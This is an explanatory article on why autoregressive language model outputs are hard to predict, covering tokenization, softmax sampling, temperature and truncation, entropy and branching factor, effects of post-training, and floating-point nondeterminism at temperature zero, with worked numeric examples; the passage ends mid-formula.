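# Why the outputs of autoregressive language models are hard to predict

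## How a language model writes one token at a time

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Software around the model then picks one piece, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the model again on the longer version. Chatbots produce their answers this way, as do agent programs that use language models to query databases or edit code. Engineers call this autoregressive generation because each output becomes part of the next input.

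The loop is easy to describe, but its results are hard to predict. The same question can get different answers a minute apart, and even someone with a full copy of the model usually has to run it to find out what it will write. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) trace the idea of predicting the next word from the words before it to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They write that models of this kind dominate today, but they expect the field to change. Some rival designs already produce a whole block of text at once.

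### From text to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or other short strings. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the input into tokens before it reaches the model.

Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats. Baptista, Stuart and Tran apply it to the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", so it becomes a new symbol, d, and the string shrinks to "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", which becomes e, leaving "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the list of available symbols has grown from three to five. On English text, the same procedure turns an alphabet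 of about a hundred characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The most common words end up as single tokens, while a rare word may take several.

### One pass of the loop

The explainer *autoregressive text generation*, on Sebastian Raschka's website, follows one pass from the prompt "Every effort moves you". The tokenizer turns the prompt into token numbers, and the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. If the chosen token is a comma, the next pass starts from the prompt plus the comma and scores candidates for the position after it. Each pass adds exactly one token. The loop ends when the chosen token is a special stop token, when the text reaches a length limit, or when a rule in the surrounding application stops it.

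The scores are called logits. The model condenses the text so far into one list of numbers, and it also holds a fixed list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To compute a token's logit, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a small constant for that token. The logit is high when the two lists match well.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates the logits for an imaginary customer-service agent with a vocabulary of four tokens. The text so far is "refund order please", which the toy model reduces to the list (1.0, 0.5). The token "lookup_order" has the list (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three tokens have logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

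Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so they cannot serve as probabilities. The softmax function converts them: raise the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the total of all the results. In symbols, the probability of token i is

p(i) = e^z(i) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(K)),

where z(i) is the logit of token i and K is the size of the vocabulary. This is the plain version, at temperature one; dividing the logits by some other number first makes the probabilities more even or less so. For the toy agent the total is about 19.125, and the result is this next-token distribution:

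| Token | Logit | e to the logit | Probability | Stretch of the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 12.182 | 0.637 | 0 to 0.637 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 3.857 | 0.202 | 0.637 to 0.839 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.142 | 0.839 to 0.981 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.019 | 0.981 to 1 |

Now the software has to settle on one token. It can always take the most probable, which is greedy decoding, and here that means "lookup_order" every time. Or it can sample, as the last column shows. The probabilities divide the line from 0 to 1 into stretches, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the token whose stretch contains the number wins. A draw of 0.30 looks up the order. A draw of 0.70 escalates the case to a human. Two customers who typed the same words can therefore get different treatment, and about one customer in fifty gets a flat refusal.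 (A real tokenizer would split names like these into several tokens, in which case the runs part ways at the first piece that differs.)

### The probability of a whole text

Each pass gives the probability of one token. The chain rule of probability extends this to a text of any length: multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after the tokens that precede it. For three tokens,

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × P(x₃ given x₁ and x₂).

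Suppose a customer asks what to do first, and the model assigns "Check" a probability of 0.5 as the opening token. After "Check", the token "the" has probability 0.6, and after "Check the", the token "order" has probability 0.4. Since 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, 12 percent of replies will begin with "Check the order". Some of those will continue, perhaps to "Check the order number". To get the probability that the whole reply is exactly "Check the order", we also multiply by the probability of the stop token, as in the formula in *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023). If that probability is 0.9, the result is 0.108.

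Each factor depends on all the tokens before it. If the first token drawn had been "Find", the probability of "the" might have been 0.3 instead of 0.6, and every later probability would have changed too. The model uses the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) to compute the factor at every position.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token of a 100-token answer had a probability of 0.9, each step would look close to certain, but the probability of that exact answer would be 0.9^100, or roughly 1 in 38,000. A prediction of the exact text would almost always be wrong, though most of the other answers may differ from it only in wording.

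### What is fixed and what is random

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, splits each step into two parts. The model computes a distribution over possible next tokens, and a sampling procedure then draws one token from it, which is the only random part of the process. The weights do not change while the model is in use, so in exact arithmetic the same text always gives the same logits and hence the same distribution. Real servers round their numbers, though, and not always in the same way, so the distribution can vary.

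Even the draw is not strictly random. As Beckers points out, the machine is deterministic, and its "random" numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of draws. Hydari and Iqbal consider two copies of a model with the same weights, prompt, sampling method and seed. At the first step, both copies compute the same distribution and receive the same draw, so they pick the same token. Their texts are still identical, so the same thing happens at every later step. Sampling is therefore repeatable, provided that the two copies actually compute identical logits.

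Setting a seed can also make samples less varied than a user expects. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides the token's probability by that number and picks the token with the largest result. If the random numbers come from the right distribution, this picks each token with exactly its assigned probability. According to *Break Step* (2026), when a user submits a batch of prompts with one seed, vLLM uses the same random numbers for every prompt at each step. Someone who submitted the same prompt a hundred times this way would in effect get the same sample a hundred times. vLLM varies the seed only when the user asks for several answers within a single request.

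A seed makes a run repeatable, but the only way to find out what the model will write with that seed is to run it. A different prompt with the same seed needs a new run, because the prompt changes the token probabilities and the same random draws can then select different tokens.

### Measuring uncertainty

Some draws are more uncertain than others, and entropy puts a number on the difference. An outcome of probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p), measured in bits: nothing for a certain event, one bit for an event with an even chance, and more for rarer ones. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

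H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because tails would be very surprising but rarely comes up. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. The toy agent's next token has an entropy of about 1.39 bits, which is more than a fair coin toss but less than the 2 bits of a choice among four equally likely options.

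### Three questions about predictability

"Can anyone predict what a language model will do?" combines several questions that have different answers. One is what the model will output in a single run, meaning one complete generation from a given prompt. Another is how the outputs are distributed over many runs of that prompt, such as how often the toy agent escalates the case. A third, which matters to a company about to release a model, is how often some behaviour will occur across all the prompts that its users will send.

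A single throw of a fair die is as unpredictable as anything with six outcomes can be, and no forecaster can expect to be right more than one time in six. The distribution over many throws is easy to predict, though. In 6,000 throws, the number of sixes will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. The company's question is like predicting the share of sixes in a casino with hundreds of dice, some of them loaded. That share depends on which dice the players pick up and how often, so it can't be predicted by studying one die, however carefully.

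The practitioners interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) said that a single output can give a false impression of a model, so they compare many. Before she had programmatic access, one of them recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times to find unusual answers.

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute the exact probability of every possible next token after any text. By the chain rule, multiplying these probabilities token by token gives the probability of a complete text, so in principle the distribution of the model's answers can be computed too. In practice, there are too many possible texts to add up their probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has up to 9.5 × 10⁹³ different texts of 20 tokens.

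To find the probability that the third token of a reply is "order", one must consider all 2.5 billion pairs of tokens that could come before it, each with its own next-token distribution. For the twentieth token, there are about 2 × 10⁸⁹ possible beginnings. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that ends in the word "love". A good model makes each token depend on all the earlier ones, so calculating the probability of that ending has to cover every possible sequence of earlier tokens. If each token were independent of the others, a single lookup would be enough, but such a model would write very poor English. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the general point that each next-token probability can take little computation while exact answers about whole texts remain impractical to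 compute.

Most behaviours that people care about are also harder to recognise than a final word. Ahmed and colleagues mention the remark "he's got some attitude!", which is snide although no single word in it is. Computing how often a model is snide would require listing the possible texts and judging each one as a whole.

The remaining option is to sample the model repeatedly. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat a single response as one draw from an unknown distribution. To estimate that distribution, they fix the prompt and the settings, run the model many times in fresh sessions, group the answers that mean the same, and count the answers in each group. This works on a commercial model whose weights are secret, and it works best where, as Beckers notes, only a limited number of answers make sense,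 as with yes/no or multiple-choice questions. It can miss rare answers.

Measuring how often a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt does not show how often it will do so after release. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that the probability of a harmful answer is sensitive to small rewordings that keep the meaning of a request, so an estimate from one wording is a poor guide to the model's behaviour in general. A released model also often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) warns that testing can therefore miss failures even when the test queries resemble the real ones. Finally, the mix of requests depends on the users, so nobody can work it out from the weights.

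## How temperature sets the range of possible outputs

The toy customer-service agent refuses about one customer in 50. Its operator can change that rate without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt by changing the temperature, which is the number the software divides every logit by before converting the logits to probabilities. The agent would refuse about one customer in 1,260 at a temperature of 0.5, and about one in 13 at a temperature of 2.

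### Dividing the logits

With temperature T, the softmax formula becomes

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / (e^(z(1)/T) + e^(z(2)/T) + … + e^(z(K)/T)).

Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 0.5 the divided logits are 4, 2 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives 54.6, 7.39 and 1, which add up to about 63, so the top token gets 54.6/63, or 0.87. The same sum at other temperatures gives these probabilities, rounded to two places:

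| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Only the gaps between logits matter. The top token's logit here is 2 higher than the bottom token's, so at temperature 1 the top token is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the gap and raises the ratio to about 55, while a temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the ratio to about 2.7. Raising each temperature-1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the same distribution. Before rescaling, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots.

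Temperature (T) never changes how the tokens rank by probability. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one, and in the limit decoding is greedy. Setting T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software takes the top token instead. As T grows, the tokens' probabilities become more equal. At any temperature above zero, every token keeps some probability, so temperature changes how often each output occurs without ruling any out.

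A moderate cut in temperature also does less than many users expect when two tokens are nearly tied. If their logits differ by 0.1, the more likely token is chosen over the other 52 percent of the time at temperature 1, 55 percent at 0.5, and only 73 percent at 0.1. Lowering the temperature therefore gives consistent choices at steps where one token was already much more likely than the rest, but much less consistent ones where the top tokens are close.

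### Cutting off the tail

A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and at most points in a text nearly all of them would be nonsense. Each may be very improbable, but their probabilities add up. Suppose one sensible token has a logit of 15 and 50,000 bad ones have a logit of 0. At temperature 1, each bad token has a probability of about 1 in 3.3 million, yet together they have a 1.5 percent chance of being chosen. If every step looked like this, 78 percent of 100-token answers would contain at least one bad token. At temperature 2, the chance of choosing a bad token at each step would be 96.5 percent, and the text would be gibberish from the start.

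Many programs discard the less probable tokens before they sample one. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches p. Min-p truncation keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

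Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and the model gives seven tokens the probabilities in the second column:

| Next token | Original | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, fraction 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.50 | 0.588 | 0.538 | 0.515 |
| good | 0.20 | 0.235 | 0.215 | 0.206 |
| cold | 0.15 | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| salty | 0.08 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| thin | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.041 |
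| blue | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| seven | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For top-p, the running totals are 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.93, so the list ends at "salty". For min-p, the cutoff is 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, so the list includes "thin".

The rules differ more on other distributions. If a story needs a name and a hundred names each have a probability of 1 percent, top-k with k = 3 discards 97 suitable names, while top-p keeps 90 and min-p keeps them all. If one token has a probability of 97 percent and no other token makes sense, top-k still keeps two bad tokens, while top-p and min-p keep none.

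Temperature can also change which tokens truncation keeps. Top-k keeps the same tokens at any temperature because the ranking stays the same. But if the software applies the temperature first, top-p and min-p work on the altered probabilities. At temperature 2, the soup distribution is so much flatter that top-p at 0.9 also keeps "blue", and min-p at 0.05 keeps all seven tokens.

Truncation, unlike temperature, can make a token impossible. Anyone who has the weights and knows the top-p setting can say for certain that the next word about the soup will not be "seven". But that prediction covers only one token at one step. If truncation excludes "thin", the model can still express a similar meaning by writing "hot, but rather watery".

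### Sharpening each token or the whole text

A low temperature favours the most probable token at each step, but it can favour less probable whole texts over more probable ones.

Suppose a text starts with token A with probability 0.6 or token B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, so each text that starts with A has a probability of 0.06. Only one ending can follow B, so that text has a probability of 0.4 and is the most probable text. At T = 0.5, the software squares the first-token probabilities, which gives 0.36 and 0.16, and divides each by their sum. It then picks A in 69 percent of runs, and the probability of the B text drops from 0.40 to 0.31. Greedy decoding never produces the B text because it always starts with A, so its output is a text that had a probability of only 0.06 before the temperature change.

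Squaring the probabilities of the whole texts instead gives each A text 0.06² = 0.0036, or 0.036 for all ten. The B text gets 0.4² = 0.16. After rescaling, only 0.036/0.196 of the texts, or 18 percent, start with A.

In symbols, sharpening whole texts means giving each text x the probability

p(x)^α / Z, where α = 1/T

and Z is the total of p(x)^α over all possible texts. Researchers call this the power distribution. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that low-temperature sampling does not produce it, and they describe the belief that it does as a common misconception. The difference comes from the order of two operations. Per-token temperature adds up the probabilities of all texts that begin with a given token and then raises the total to the power α. The power distribution requires raising each text's probability to that power first and adding afterwards. A therefore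 gets (10 × 0.06)² = 0.36 under one procedure and 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 under the other.

Sampling from the power distribution one token at a time requires correcting each token's weight for everything that might come next. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) gives the exact rule, which is to multiply a token's low-temperature weight by the sum, over all possible continuations, of each continuation's probability raised to the power α. In the example, the correction is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 after A and 1 after B, which changes the weights from 0.36 and 0.16 to 0.036 and 0.16. The sum is easy to compute with two tokens, but with a real model it runs over every text that could follow, and is the same impossible sum that prevents us from computing a model's distribution of answers.

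Karan and Du try to get round this with a method from statistical physics, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The software writes a draft, picks a random position in it, rewrites everything from there on and then decides whether to keep the rewrite. The probability of keeping it is

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old from new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new from old)]),

where q is the probability that the rewriting step would turn one text into the other. Z appears above and below the line and cancels out, so nobody has to compute it. If the process runs for long enough, it produces texts with the frequencies of the power distribution, although "long enough" can grow exponentially with the length of the text. To shorten the wait, Karan and Du build the answer up in blocks of 192 tokens and make ten attempts at a rewrite after each block.

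The new sampler was designed to improve reasoning in small open models, and with α = 4 it did. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6 percent at temperature 1, 69.0 percent at temperature 0.25, and 74.8 percent with the new sampler. A copy trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, solved 78.5 percent. The sampler generated almost nine times as many tokens as an ordinary run. Lowering the temperature, which required no extra computation, accounted for about 19 points of the 25-point improvement.

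Talwar and colleagues doubt that the rest comes from sampling the power distribution. They find that at α = 4, nearly all the rewrites the algorithm accepts are more probable than the text they replace. It therefore moves towards probable texts and gets stuck there, whereas a true sampler would keep moving. They also tested a related sampler that develops many drafts in parallel, and compared it with a much cruder procedure that writes 16 drafts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, the sampler reached 70.6 percent and the crude procedure 70.0 percent, compared with 63.1 percent for low temperature alone.

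They then trained models to match the power distribution directly. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4 percent after this training, up from 75.4 percent at low temperature, but the untuned version collapsed into answers that were far too short. A text's probability shrinks with its length, so short texts start with an advantage, which sharpening increases. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 10-token answer is about 13,000 times as probable as a particular 100-token answer. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the shorter answer about 3 × 10¹⁶ times as probable.

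Lowering the temperature reduces variety at each step, but it doesn't guarantee the model's most probable answer. Users may not want that answer anyway, since it may hardly be an answer at all.

### Counting the plausible texts

Entropy measures, in bits, how wide the range of outputs is at a given temperature. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is the number of equally likely options that would produce the same uncertainty. A fair coin has two effective options, and a choice among four equally likely tokens has four. The toy agent's four tokens have unequal probabilities, so they amount to 1.6 effective options at temperature 0.5, 2.6 at temperature 1 and 3.4 at temperature 2.

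For a whole text of N tokens, the same calculation uses the average entropy per token:

B = 2^(H/N),

where H is the total entropy, in bits, of the model's distribution over texts of that length. B is the branching factor, and B^N is the effective number of texts. Picture a tree in which every branch splits into B new ones at each step.

Even a small number of effective choices per step allows a huge number of outputs. With only 1.2 effective choices per step, a 100-token answer has 1.2¹⁰⁰ effective versions, or about 80 million, and a 1,000-token answer has roughly 10⁷⁹. Still, 80 million is a minute fraction of the 10⁴⁷⁰ or so strings of 100 tokens that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows. The model will almost certainly stay within a tiny part of what it could write, but that part is still far too large for anyone to guess the text.

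The branching factor is an average, so it doesn't show where the choices are. A 100-step text with 1.2 options at every step has about as many effective versions as one with 90 certain steps and ten steps with 6.2 options each. The choices at those ten steps may change what the answer says, or only its wording, such as "big" instead of "large".

### Why almost every output is improbable

If a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time is tossed a hundred times, the most probable sequence is all heads, but it comes up only once in about 38,000 attempts. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, so one of them comes up in 13 percent of attempts. About 94 percent of attempts have between five and fifteen tails.

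Information theorists call the sequences that tend to occur the typical set. Each one is very improbable, but together they have nearly all the probability. The most probable sequence is not in the set. Every sequence in the set has an average surprise per toss close to the coin's entropy, 0.47 bits, and the average gets closer as sequences get longer. This is called the asymptotic equipartition property. Its simplest version requires the draws to be independent and to come from the same distribution.

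Language models break both requirements, since each token changes the distribution for the next. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version that survives this. They compare two averages along a text that the model has generated. One is the average surprise of the tokens that the software actually drew:

l = −(1/N) × [log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂ given x₁) + … ].

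The other, h, is the average entropy of the N distributions from which the model drew the tokens. For any positive ε, the probability that l and h differ by more than ε goes to zero as the text gets longer.

The proof works because entropy is expected surprise. At each step the token may be more or less surprising than expected, but given everything written so far, the expected difference is zero. The differences therefore don't tend to accumulate in one direction. Their total typically grows with the square root of N, so their average approaches zero as N grows. The theorem does require a limit on how surprising any single token can be. Mudireddy and colleagues set this limit by assuming that every token that can occur has at least some minimum probability, such as 10⁻¹⁰, which caps the surprise of one token at about 33 bits. They say that any practical model easily satisfies this assumption.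 The proof does not require the text's statistics to stay the same from beginning to end.

The conclusion is weaker than for the coin. The coin's average surprise settles at one constant, known before the first toss. A language model's average surprise settles near the entropy of the path that the particular text took, and another run from the same prompt may take a different path. For example, after some prompt, half of all runs might list random digits, at 3.3 bits per digit, and the other half might repeat one sentence, at almost zero bits. The theorem holds for both kinds of run, but neither has an average surprise close to the average over all runs, which is about 1.7 bits.

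Nobody can compute l or h for a run before the run exists, so the theorem does not predict the text. It does give a reliable statistical signature of text that a model has written at its own settings, which Mudireddy and colleagues suggest using to detect such text. It also lets researchers measure the branching factor of long texts with little computation.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which is also the least surprising one. Whenever the model is uncertain about the next token, the surprise of the chosen token is therefore lower than the entropy of the distribution. Long greedy texts also tend to get stuck in repetition.

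### How post-training narrows the range

Developers first train a base model to predict text from a very large collection. They then train it on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, which turns it into an assistant. This second phase, called post-training, affects the range of outputs more than most users ever will by changing the temperature.

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models before and after post-training. For each prompt, they drew 50 outputs at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For short outputs, they calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step. For long outputs, they relied on the theorem by Mudireddy and colleagues and used the average surprise of the chosen tokens, which takes much less computation to calculate. They averaged over the 50 outputs, converted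 the result into a number of options and then averaged over the prompts. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories and prompts made of random characters.

Base models had a branching factor roughly two to five times as high as their post-trained counterparts. At the start of the output, the gap could be as wide as 12 versus 1.2. (An earlier version of the paper gave these figures as averages for entire outputs, a much stronger claim.) If both figures held for five tokens, the base model would have about 249,000 effective openings and the post-trained model two or three. The effect is visible in how many chatbot replies start the same way.

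The branching factor usually also fell as the text went on. Yang and colleagues found the same decline after prompts of random characters, which have no subject. This is evidence against explaining the decline by the model settling on a plan or having less left to say about its subject. When they replaced the first part of the model's text with random tokens and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped and then fell again, in both base and post-trained models. They conclude that conditioning on its own output generally narrows a model's distribution, and that post-training sets how low the branching factor starts and how steeply it drops early on.

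The branching factor can rise again when a model receives new information. Yang and colleagues gave models a task, a half-finished plan and a message from the environment. When the message reported an event that wrecked part of the plan, the next steps had a higher branching factor than when everything went as expected. The effect was weaker in heavily post-trained models. More detailed prompts did not reliably narrow the range of outputs. In one task, a longer list of words to avoid sometimes widened it.

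The stage of post-training that most reduces the branching factor depends on the model. Yang and colleagues examined OLMo-2, whose developers released copies from intermediate stages. In the 7-billion-weight version, training on example answers cut the branching factor for stories by 42 percent, compared with 21 percent for training on preferences. In the 13-billion-weight version, the figures were 15 and 26 percent.

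One explanation for the narrowing is that post-training mostly teaches a model to start in a certain style, with tokens such as "Sure", and that the base model already had a narrow set of continuations for texts that start that way. To test this, researchers let a base model write most of each answer but had a small post-trained model supply a word whenever the base model was unsure. The base model's branching factor dropped quickly, which shows that a few words can move a base model into a narrow range of continuations. The result doesn't rule out that post-training changes other things too.

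If there are few plausible tokens at most steps, temperature should have less to work on. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models:

| Model | Accuracy at T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy at T = 1, no truncation | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, post-trained | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
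| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |

Post-training made both models less sensitive. The large post-trained model lost less than 10 percent of its accuracy and the small one lost a fifth, although Yang and colleagues summarize the loss for post-trained models as less than 10 percent. Both models date from 2024, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

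Two models can have equally many ways to continue a text, while one changes its answer far more often than the other. Yang and colleagues call the branching factor a strong predictor of how much a model's results vary between samples, but they report the same branching factor, 1.23, for two models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The standard deviation of accuracy on single answers was 27.1 for the model with 8 billion weights and 14.3 for the one with 70 billion.

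### Similar content in different words

The DeepSeek result is less odd than it looks, because the branching factor counts texts and most differences between texts don't change the answer. Entropy makes it possible to separate the two. Sort all possible texts into groups with the same meaning. Then

entropy of the text = entropy of the meaning + average entropy of the wording within a meaning.

At 1.2 choices per step, a 100-token answer has a total entropy of 26.3 bits. Suppose the model recommends the same restaurant in 90 percent of runs and one other in the remaining 10 percent. The choice of restaurant accounts for 0.47 bits, and the wording for the other 25.8. Someone who always guessed the more common restaurant would be right nine times in ten, even though nobody could predict the exact text of the next answer.

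The same holds for creative writing, where users want varied content but may get only varied phrasing. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) points out that outputs can draw on a broad vocabulary and still say essentially the same thing. He asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, for a love story about a nurse. By default the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening words made the nurse male, the stories included more same-sex couples. Some runs that opened with a nurse "and his partner" twisted the sentence so that the nurse was the woman. This is one prompt and one model, but it shows a preference that a measure of vocabulary would miss.

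According to the research that Rios-Sialer reviews, raising the temperature adds incoherence faster than it adds novelty. This may be because a higher temperature in the softmax function flattens every next-token distribution, including those where only one token makes sense. A writer who wants the model to describe a different nurse needs different odds at only a few steps, but a higher temperature adds most of its extra randomness at the other steps.

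Rios-Sialer argues that outputs are so similar because generative models exaggerate patterns that already dominate their training data, and post-training then narrows the outputs further. Different companies that train on much of the same public text and reward similar kinds of answers could well end up with models that tend to produce the same content. For example, if two models each include a lighthouse keeper in 90 percent of their stories set at sea, then a pair of stories, one from each model, will both feature a lighthouse keeper 81 percent of the time, although the two stories will practically never match word for word. Comparing the models' branching factors would not reveal this overlap. Finding it would require sampling both models many times and grouping the stories by what happens in them.

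## Why outputs can differ at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same weights and prompt should always produce the same text. Yet people who repeatedly send the same prompt to a server at temperature zero often get different texts back. Horace He traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025). The computer rounds as it adds numbers, so the result can depend on the order of addition, which varies with how busy the server is.

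### Order changes the sum

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

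Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight binary digits, or between two and three decimal ones. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap. FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps 24 binary digits, gives the same result in both orders here, but the order can still change its result in other sums.

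Each logit is a sum of many products, and the numbers in those products come from long chains of earlier sums. Adding in a different order can therefore change the logits slightly, but that doesn't explain why a server would change the order from one run to the next.

### Why parallel threads are not the cause

The usual explanation is the way GPUs work. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, has many cores that calculate at the same time. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. Yuan and colleagues mention this kind of thread scheduling as the source of the varying order. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, also attribute the differences to an arbitrary order of execution, and add that chaotic dynamics amplify them.

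Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation. Cores can add to a shared total in that way, but the computation of logits typically doesn't, because programmers have found ways to avoid it with almost no loss of speed. They assign each sum to a single core, or they let several cores add up parts of a sum and then combine the parts in a fixed order. The lab multiplied the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and the results were identical to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give the same outputs both times.

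Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU. Each of these can change the order of addition without any race between threads, so the measurements are valid whether or not such races occur.

### How other people's requests change the order

A server processes requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. A user controls only their own request, not the others in the batch.

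The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work according to the size of the batch. With a large batch, each core can add up all the terms for its own part of the output. With a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so it is faster to split each sum among several cores and combine the partial sums. In the three-digit example, one core adding from left to right would get 1,000, but if a second core added 4 + 4, the total would be 1,010.

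The order of addition can vary in three operations. Normalisation rescales a list of numbers using the average of their squares, which requires a sum over the whole list. In matrix multiplication, each output number is a sum of products. The kernels compute the output in blocks, and when a batch is too small to fill a block, they may switch to a hardware instruction that adds in a different order. Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, sums over the text so far. If there are 1,000 earlier tokens, a kernel may split them into four groups of 250 when spare cores are available and into fewer groups when they aren't. The order in attention can also depend on whether the server processed a long prompt in one piece or several, and on whether it had stored results for part of the prompt.

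A calculation is batch-invariant if a request gets the same numerical result regardless of which other requests are in the batch. Standard kernels don't have this property. The other requests affect only how the sums are split up, so no content leaks from one user's request to another's. Thinking Machines Lab notes that servers using other kinds of chips have the same problem.

### When rounding changes a word

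A tiny shift in the logits changes the output of greedy decoding only if the top two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show one such case in BF16. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run of the same prompt, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so the software chose "have" instead. The probabilities in the first run correspond to a logit gap of 0.125, which is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, one rounding step was enough to close the gap.

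In the experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, such flips led to 80 different texts from one prompt. The lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 235 billion weights, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The most common text came up 78 times, so someone who always guessed it would have been right in 7.8 percent of runs.

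All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". That split produced only two groups, so most of the variety must have come from near-ties later in the texts. When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

The risk of a flip adds up over a long answer, even if it is tiny at each step. If two runs have a probability p of choosing different tokens at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability that they differ somewhere in n tokens is

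1 − (1 − p)^n.

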